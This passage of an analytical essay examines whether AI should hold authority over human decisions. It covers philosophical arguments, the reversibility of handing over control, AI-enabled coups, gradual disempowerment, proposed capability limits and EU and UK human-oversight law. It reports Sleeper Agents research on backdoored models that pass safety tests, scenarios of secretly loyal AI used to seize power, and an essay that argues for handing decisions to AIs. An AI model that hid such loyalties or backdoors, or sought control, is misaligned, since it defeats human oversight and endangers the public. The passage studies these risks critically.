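Estlund's argument applies easily to AI in one respect. A reasonable citizen has at least as much reason to distrust a model as to distrust an economist, because a company with its own interests chose the model's training data and goals. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* similarly argues that AI perceives more only in the areas where its design makes perception easier.

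In another respect, Estlund's argument applies poorly to AI, because engineers can test a model on a million past decisions to see how often it was right, which nobody can do with an economist. If self-driving cars built up a long enough safety record, it would no longer be reasonable to doubt that they brake better than people, and Estlund's objection to letting them brake would have little force. The objection would still apply to inheritance tax, where people disagree about what a good result would be.

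*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defines an epistemic authority as a person or system whose word others have good reason to believe in a particular field, at a particular time, and for a particular purpose. An AI tool could be an authority on brain bleeds, for example, until the hospital buys new scanners. Even before then, that wouldn't make it an authority on who should get treatment first.

### When good results might be enough

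The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favorable to letting AI decide. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which asks whether a superintelligence could hold a limited governing role, Raz thought an authority was legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already had reason to do. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they do need to assess its track record. Someone with diabetes who lets an insulin pump set her doses fits this description, because she wanted steady blood sugar before she had the pump and the readings show whether she is getting it.

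The paper finds that rule by a superintelligence would fail stricter tests. The philosopher John Rawls required a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and Jürgen Habermas required law that people could trace back to discussion among free and equal citizens. Even Raz's test becomes hard to apply as the AI's power grows. The record an AI earns while people can still switch it off is weaker evidence of how it would behave once they could not, just as a politician's conduct before an election is an imperfect guide to the years after it.

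Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, goes further than Raz. He denies that anyone has a basic moral right to a share of political power, because a vote is power over other people as well as over oneself. He thinks we should choose whichever form of government produces the best results over time, judged by how well it protects people's rights and lives. He was writing about human governments, but his principle doesn't require human rulers, and his position is the most open to rule by AI of all these. But because he judges results over the long run, anyone who uses his principle to defend AI rule has to count the years in which the arrangement might go wrong.

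In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan discusses a reply to Estlund from Jason Brennan, a political philosopher who wants to restrict voting by the uninformed. Brennan agrees that superior knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but he argues that incompetence takes that right away. A defendant whose jurors ignored the evidence has a complaint against them even if she can't name anyone with a better claim to sit on the jury, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against ignorant voters.

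Brennan's argument, applied to AI, bases the competence objection on the rights of the people harmed by worse decisions. A patient could say that the hospital had no right to expose her to a doctor's error when it owned a machine that would not have made it. But Brennan's jurors were incompetent because they failed to do their job, and a careful doctor does not become incompetent when a better machine arrives. If the doctor really is unfit to decide, it follows only that someone else should. If the hospital's managers choose the machine and can stop using it, they still hold the authority and must answer for the choice.

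An essay from Forethought, an organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, extends the argument from facts to values. It recommends handing decisions to AIs capable of philosophical reflection, arguing that they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit horrendous moral errors. The essay responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the current path would disenfranchise far more beings, possibly including conscious machines. It adds that giving AIs basic political rights would be one way to hand over decisions.

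People have committed horrendous moral errors, including slavery, which supports the essay's doubts about human judgement. But a surgeon can eventually find out whether the scan showed a bleed. If an AI announced that humanity was wrong about some moral question, people could check the answer only against their own moral judgement, which the essay argues they should set aside.

### The threat of algocracy

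Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps but is much warier of handing public decisions to machines. *The threat of algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) adapts Estlund's discussion of epistocracy to algorithms. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms make or shape public decisions. He sets aside the usual complaint about privacy and asks whether citizens can still take part. If the algorithms are too complicated for them to follow, citizens may get good decisions but have no real share in making them.

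Danaher considers two responses. Resistance means keeping algorithms out of public decisions or limiting them to methods people can understand. Accommodation means accepting the algorithms and finding a way for people to keep up, perhaps by enhancing human abilities. He doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things we value about how societies decide. Resistance would also face the competence objection, because allowing only methods people can understand may exclude the most accurate ones.

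The comparison with human experts fails for an AI system that no human expert understands. Citizens who distrust the central bank's economists can hire economists of their own, and in a generation their children could join the bank. Neither remedy would help much against such a system. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Elections might then continue without voters understanding what they were choosing between.

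Danaher's worry applies when an opaque system also decides what to aim for. Few passengers understand how an aircraft's autopilot works, but this does not damage democracy, because regulators test the autopilot against an aim that everybody shares. The philosopher Seth Lazar reaches a stricter conclusion in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He thinks it extremely unlikely that an AI exercising power over people could be a justified authority, even if engineers solved every technical safety problem, because a society that handed over self-government in important areas would no longer determine its own course. He would prevent anyone from deploying an all-powerful AI, however well aligned.

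### What it is worth to be able to take power back

Someone who cares only about results, as Arneson does, can set Lazar's objection aside. But they must still care whether people could reverse a decision to hand control to AI, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters.

Suppose rule by AI makes society better off than human rule by 1 unit a year, perhaps measured in lives saved. Each year there is also a 1% chance that the AI's conduct diverges from what the public wants, and a year of divergence leaves society 20 units worse off. If people correct every divergence within the year, the expected gain from AI rule is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20, or 0.79 units a year. AI rule is then better than human rule on average, and it remains so for as long as people can make the correction.

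Now suppose nobody can ever correct the AI. It is still on course in year n with probability 0.99ⁿ, and otherwise society loses 20 units that year and every year after. The expected value of year n is therefore 21 × 0.99ⁿ − 20.

| Year | Expected value if people correct divergence within the year | Expected value if nobody can ever correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| 2 | +0.79 | +0.58 |
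| 3 | +0.79 | +0.38 |
| 4 | +0.79 | +0.17 |
| 5 | +0.79 | −0.03 |
| 10 | +0.79 | −1.01 |
| 20 | +0.79 | −2.82 |

The two arrangements look identical in the first year. By the fifth, the irreversible one has a negative expected value for the year, and by the ninth its total expected losses exceed its total expected gains. The AI would most likely still be performing well at that point, with about a 91% chance of never having diverged, so the public could not tell from its record that the arrangement was a bad bet.

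The numbers are invented, but raising the yearly gain from 1 to 10 only delays the turning point to year 41, and cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% only delays it to year 49. As long as the risk stays the same every year, divergence eventually becomes likely and the permanent loss outweighs the gain. If the risk instead began at 1% and halved each year, because engineers kept learning how to make the AI safer, the expected value would level off at about +0.58 and never turn negative. Showing that the risk is low today is therefore not enough, and supporters of a permanent handover need evidence that it will fall quickly.

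People may also be able to correct a divergence, but only slowly. If each divergence lasted two years before people ended it and restored the arrangement, the long-run average would be about +0.58 a year. If each lasted five years, the gain would disappear. Five years is roughly one parliamentary term, so a right to vote the AI out at the next election might not be enough by itself.

People would also have to want to correct the AI and know how. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on permission that people can withdraw, and asks who would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent. A comment on the essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that institutions can continue to exist formally while losing the competence to take back control. For example, a hospital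 that has not trained a radiologist in twenty years can switch off the AI that reads its scans, but it will have nobody to read them instead.

The calculation is unfair to AI in one way, because it scores human rule at zero every year and includes no disasters under it. Suppose human governments also faced a 1% yearly risk of an equally bad and permanent catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a dictatorship nobody could overthrow, and that AI rule would remove that risk. AI rule would then score higher than human rule in every year, even if it could not be reversed.

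## Arguments that human control is dangerous or cannot last

AI might make it easier to set up a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, which is among the worst things human rule could produce. Who controls an AI matters more as the AI becomes more reliably obedient.

### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. They wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commandos refused, and the coup collapsed within days. So far, anyone who has taken over a country has needed thousands of other people to go along with it.

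Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for many people's cooperation in seizing power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could build models that passed every safety test but secretly served her, then sell them to the army. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest models to themselves and use the models' skill at hacking, planning and persuasion to gain power until nobody could stop them.

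This is a forecast, but researchers can already test part of it. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The result suggests that a buyer cannot rely on a model's good behaviour in tests, though inserting flaws in code is very different from an army being disloyal.

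Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several institutions. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Making an AI the ruler would not prevent human misuse, because whoever trains the AI shapes its goals. A plotter would only have to act earlier, during training. The proposed safeguards work by giving more people the power to say no, which supports dispersing human control rather than reducing it.

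An AI that refuses to help with a coup limits what its users can do, but it has not taken over the government, any more than a soldier who won't fire on a crowd has. The harder problem is that a model could also refuse a lawful order, such as one to help arrest a general who is plotting a coup. Requiring a judge to confirm such orders would be slower, but it would prevent any one person from commanding the system alone.

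Someone who seizes power by replacing people with AI also has nobody left to check the AI. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, it could keep that power for itself.

OpenAI has written that it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". To show that it means this, it would have to let outsiders check whether its models are secretly loyal to its executives. Anthropic, Google and Meta would have to do the same.

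### The price of keeping people involved

Competition may push even leaders who want to keep people in charge to hand control to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede substantial control to AI, and perhaps become unable to compete at all.

Suppose two freight companies use AI to quote prices. Customers wait an hour if a manager checks each quote and a second if nobody does. The table shows invented yearly profits, in millions of pounds.

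| | Rival keeps its managers | Rival drops its managers |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its managers** | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company drops its managers** | Company 4, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

If the rival keeps its managers, the company earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival drops its managers, the company earns 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. The company earns more by dropping its managers in either case, and the rival faces the same choice. Both companies therefore end up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would earn if both kept their managers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

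A regulator could change the result by fining any company that drops its managers. A fine of 2 million would be enough if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, the expected fine would be 1 million, exactly what a company gains by cheating. The regulator would then have to catch more offenders or raise the fine. Airlines compete fiercely on price, yet they all put two pilots in large passenger jets because regulators require it.

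The companies might also keep their managers without a regulator. If each can see what the other does, a company that drops its managers gains 1 million this year but loses 2 million in every later year, once its rival has dropped its managers too. The prospect of those losses deters a company only if both expect to be competing for years. A developer that thinks its next model could put it permanently ahead has much less reason to fear how its rivals respond.

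The game also assumes that customers value speed over accuracy. If unchecked quotes contained so many errors that customers left, companies would profit from keeping the managers and there would be no dilemma. The objection therefore gets stronger as AI improves and human checks add little except delay. At that point a company loses nothing by removing people, but the public may still lose the ability to change course, and no company has to account for that loss.

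In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that developers must improve their models more slowly. He also wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He may be right, but every company in a race can give a similar reason for staying in it. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation alongside steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

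Guarding against coups can also conflict with slowing a race. One person would find it harder to take control of several independent developers than of one, but each developer would have more rivals to outpace. Common rules that bind all developers would ease this conflict if someone could enforce them across borders.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on such rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and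 Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and said that OpenAI had already paused some training despite the competitive disadvantage.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text; lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a week earlier, using the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers call the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76.

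In his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees two problems with it. Each developer tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. Perplexity also describes a model only after its first stage of training, so a developer that had reached the cap could put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good outputs. Kaplan thinks that shift might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

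Kaplan works for a rival, but his objections seem right. A neutral body could solve the first problem by testing every developer's models on the same secret text. It would need a different measure to solve the second.

Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not where it should be. As Constantin points out, they also don't say who would check that developers complied or what would happen to one that didn't. In the freight game, this is like two companies agreeing that managers are important without agreeing on inspections or fines, so each would still earn more by cheating.

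The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) goes further. His commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, which shares the proposal's title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first draft, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if someone outside the company judged the demonstration. But OpenAI wrote the draft and could have named a judge. The draft also leaves "society" to decide how far AI should surpass people, and society has no office that a developer could report to.

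### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI obeyed orders. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them, and AI could remove that need. They therefore do not think that winning the AI race, or even calling it off, would be enough to preserve that influence.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. They also influence institutions because institutions need them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights. Businesses make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour.

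If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and governments would tax AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in others. Companies that had replaced their workers could spend some of the profits lobbying against laws that protect workers, and AI-run police could make it harder to protest.

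Human oversight of individual decisions would not stop a government from cutting benefits. Careful, well-trained people could review everything a benefit agency's AI does and ensure that every family receives exactly what the rules allow. But if few people pay income tax or have jobs from which to strike, the government risks less by halving the benefit. The reviewers would then enforce the lower amount, because they check only whether payments follow the rules.

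People can also lose influence over a decision they still formally make. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who models this process with the mathematician Alvin Moon, calls one form of it agenda control. For example, a cabinet could choose freely between three budgets without learning that an AI had discarded a fourth that most ministers would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he proposes "agency audits" to estimate how each new model would affect human decision-making. Warning signs might include people overruling AI less often, having less time to decide, or giving it a wider range of tasks. The first sign is ambiguous, because people should also overrule an AI less often if it makes fewer mistakes.

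Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on two assumptions that can be questioned. The first is that AI will keep improving until machines outcompete people at almost everything, including governing. Progress has been fast, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume it will be uninterrupted. The second is that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy questions in a 2014 study of American politics and found that average citizens had little independent influence compared with economic elites and organised business. If that is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and are also less able to defend it.

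The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But Norwegians also pay high taxes and staff their own army and civil service, so neither Norway nor any other country can yet show what would happen if a state needed its people for none of these things. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, which seems a good reason to measure it early.

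### Which public should decide

Suppose people do keep their influence, and the US Congress votes to let a developer release a model that makes cyberattacks easier. Criminals then use the model to wipe a Kenyan hospital's records. The hospital's patients had no vote in electing that Congress. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a majority of them, a little over 2% of humanity, could accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

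A democracy cannot decide by vote who belongs to the people, because someone would first have to settle who could take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. Most electorates inherited their boundaries from wars, treaties and empires.

One answer is to give a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone, this would mean giving virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people everywhere should have a democratic say in the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. A worldwide vote could let majorities elsewhere decide matters that mainly concern one country. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give people influence in proportion to their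 stake in a decision, but then someone has to measure the stakes.

Arash Abizadeh argues that people have a right to a say in how a state coerces them, so a state owes a democratic justification for its borders to the foreigners they keep out as well as to its citizens. On this view, a Kenyan company that American export rules stop from buying AI chips has a strong claim. The hospital suffered more but has a weaker claim, because Congress never ordered it to do anything. Coercion therefore seems a poor test for a technology whose worst effects could reach people who have never used it.

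David Miller argues that democracy should stay within bounded communities because it works better among people who trust one another. States would then have to protect outsiders by other means, such as treaties or a right to sue. This is probably the most workable answer for AI, though it works better for some risks than for others. Kenya can ban a chatbot from its schools alone, but it needs agreements with other governments to deal with an attack launched from abroad.

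None of these theories supports leaving the decision to the developers. If it is unfair for 2% of humanity to decide, letting a company's board decide can hardly be fairer.

### If AI systems have interests

The arguments so far concern only people's interests. There is also a small but growing literature on whether AI systems might have interests. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility of some AI systems being conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) found a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI, since developers confine, monitor, deceive and alter their models in ways that would raise serious ethical questions if anyone did the same to a person.

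Nobody knows whether any current system has experiences. A model's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned from human writing and its developer can train it to claim or deny feelings. The question still matters despite this uncertainty, and a developer that profits from a model has an interest in denying that it has experiences.

Even if some AI systems have interests, it does not follow that they should govern. Children and animals have interests that limit what adults may do to them, but neither group votes. A defender of AI rights could reply that adults exclude children for lack of competence, which may not be true of a future AI. A harder problem is that digital minds could multiply very quickly, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win an election by running more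 copies.

AI interests would therefore matter more to how people should use their authority than to whether they should have it. For example, they might be a reason not to train a model in ways that seem to distress it. They would be a weaker reason not to switch a model off, since a developer that keeps a copy can restart it.

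## What the law asks of the person who oversees a decision

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the overseer's job in more detail than most AI laws. It is good evidence of what legislators think oversight involves, but a law cannot establish that anyone is able to do the job it describes.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Annex I covers AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The agent that stopped a mother's benefit would fall under Annex III, and the hospital's brain-scan tool normally under Annex I.

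Most of Article 14 binds the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable the overseer to do five listed things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under clause (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly. In the benefit case, the caseworker would need to know that the agent can mistake three months of late wages for one month's income. A supplier that never tested how the agent handles late wages could not tell her this, so the clause indirectly requires testing.

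Clause (b) requires the provider to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. This looks like the weakest of the five clauses, because a caseworker can pass a course on automation bias and still approve ninety files without opening any of them. Only experiments can show whether awareness of the bias helps.

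Under clause (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. The words "income above limit" gave the caseworker a conclusion but no way to check it. A screen showing the payment, the months it covered and the legal limit might have let her spot the mistake in seconds.

Under clause (d), she must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. But Article 14 does not mention workload. If she has to clear ninety files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has five minutes for each. If a proper check takes fifteen minutes, she can check only thirty of the ninety.

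Clause (e) adds the power to halt the system "in a safe state", through a stop button or something similar. What counts as safe depends on the system. If stopping the benefit agent also stopped everyone's payments, few caseworkers would dare to press the button. A safer design would keep paying people until someone had checked their files.

None of these clauses requires a person to approve each output, so a provider can often choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

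The word "separately" matters as much as the requirement for two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will accept only one false match in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the figure rises towards one in five.

However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the check is considered disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation. Legislators could have limited the exemption to emergencies, such as a search for an abducted child, when police may have no time to find a second reviewer.

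### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may pose a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If an Annex III system helps make a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that person.

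An employer who demands ninety files a day is arguably not providing the necessary support, but the Act does not define support and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Act specifies who must appoint the overseer and what qualities that person needs, so McClune (2026) is a little unfair to complain, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the rule. Still, a deployer could appoint almost anyone and call them competent.

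Regulators will need some way to check whether human oversight meets the law's requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a stop button exists and that staff have training certificates. To find out whether the staff catch errors, the inspector might have to slip a hundred known errors into their files and count how many they approve. This takes more work, and the inspector would have to repeat it when the system or the workload changed.

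The Act also gives the affected person a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires it to be "clear and meaningful" and to cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's own view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The mother could demand an explanation even though a caseworker approved the decision. A patient whose scan an AI misread usually could not, because Annex III does not list ordinary diagnosis.

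### Which duties apply today

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a law meant to simplify the Act, came into force and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards that providers can follow, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

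| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deployers and providers support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies |
| Article 14: design for human oversight | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26: competent, supported overseers | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 86: explanation of a decision | Start date of 2 August 2026 has passed, but its effect is uncertain |
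| EU data protection limits on automated decisions | Apply |
| UK's revised limits on automated decisions | Apply |

It is unclear whether people can already use the right in Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a delay to the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies. However, the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

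Waiting for technical standards is a fair reason to delay some of the design duties, since without them a provider may not know how much testing is enough. But it is a poor reason to delay Article 26, because a benefits agency doesn't need one to give its staff time to read a payslip.

### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

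The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 judgment in SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighed the data behind its score. It argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

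The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the agency could refuse to give one on the grounds that it had decided nothing, and the lender did not know how the score worked.

The benefit agency's software supplier might face the same argument if caseworkers almost always follow the agent's recommendation. The Court did not say how often people must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, so an agency's record of how often its staff disagree with the system could be important evidence.

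In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, decided in 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know why. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. The mother, for instance, could learn that the agent would have continued her benefit if her employer had paid her monthly.

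The credit agency also said that its methods were trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 of the AI Act may have little practical effect because this GDPR right already offers similar protection. Article 86 could still help where a person really made the final decision, since the GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions.

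### Britain relaxes its rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Erskine-Fox describes the change, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been freer to let machines make significant decisions alone, provided they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Limits remain tighter for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

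The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) does improve one definition. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so rubber-stamping should not count as involvement. But ministers can declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain the same power. A government that wanted faster decisions could use it to classify a very brief check as meaningful.

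Many employers seem not to know when the safeguards apply. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but the finding suggests that a company can lose meaningful human involvement without noticing. The ICO consulted on new guidance in March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

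Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the wider law for over a year. In its report of 14 September 2026, it found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. In Crick's summary of the passage, reviewers must be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also finds that the law gives powerful developers too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. Better rules for caseworkers would not limit that freedom.

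The committee therefore wants an AI Bill with duties for everyone in the supply chain, stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, and a single regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

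The government's reply was due by 14 November, but the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, says that none had appeared. The day before the letter, Burnham had called on other nations to keep humans in control of AI. Parliament can question ministers about the delay, but the committee cannot make them adopt its recommendations.

### What one person can be expected to do

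Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that better wording would solve the problem. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argues that these policies generally depend on oversight that research suggests people cannot reliably provide. The promise of oversight can also reassure the public about a faulty system and make it easier for an agency to adopt one.

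He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and he would let the public review both before the system goes live. The final AI Act addresses part of his criticism by requiring that overseers have training, authority and support, but it does not generally require deployers to prove that their overseers catch errors.

Before testing an overseer, an agency would have to know what that person is supposed to do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify nine possible roles. The person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, make a decision seem justified, or treat the affected person with dignity. They may also take responsibility, stand in for human values, slow the process down, help people use the system, or keep a human in a job.

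These roles can conflict. A caseworker who is supposed to correct errors needs good data and a quiet room, while one who is supposed to treat claimants with dignity needs time to talk to them. If her role is to slow the system down, her manager should not judge her by how many files she clears. If she is there only to take responsibility, she is what Elish called a moral crumple zone. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks, which mostly fits the corrective role, so a system could comply even if nobody listened to the claimants.

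In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux argues that institutions should expect overseers to fail and plan for it. He borrows from democracies, which guard against dishonest rulers by limiting terms of office, dividing decisions among several people, and requiring officials to give reasons that others can challenge. A benefits agency could similarly rotate its reviewers, have a second person recheck a sample of files, and publish how often its staff overrule the system.

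The duty seems better placed with the agency than with the caseworker, who cannot shorten her own queue or redesign her screen. But institutions have reasons to hide their failures, so somebody outside the agency has to review its checks. Caseworkers should still answer for their own carelessness.

### A checklist for the overseer

The checklist below is suggested by the legal texts and their critics. Its biggest gap is protection for the overseer. The GDPR forbids employers to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job, but the AI Act gives overseers no equivalent. An employer could give the caseworker every power in Article 14 and then deny her a promotion for using them.

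| | What the overseer needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Know** | What the system does badly, and signs that it is malfunctioning | Article 14 |
| | How to interpret its output, and the pull of automation bias | Article 14 |
| | Which role she is there to perform | Crootof, Kaminski and Price; no express rule in the AI Act |
| **Be able to** | See the evidence and reach an independent view | Joint Committee's report |
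| | Disregard, override or reverse an output | Article 14 |
| | Stop the system safely | Article 14 |
| | Spend enough time on each case | Arguably part of "support" in Article 26 |
| **Be protected in** | Disagreeing without losing pay, promotion or her job | Implied at most by "authority" and "support" in Article 26 |
| | Reporting her employer's breaches of the AI Act | EU whistleblower law, through Article 87 |
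| | Refusing to take the blame for faults she could not have seen | No express rule in the AI Act |

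## What the law asks of developers of the most capable models

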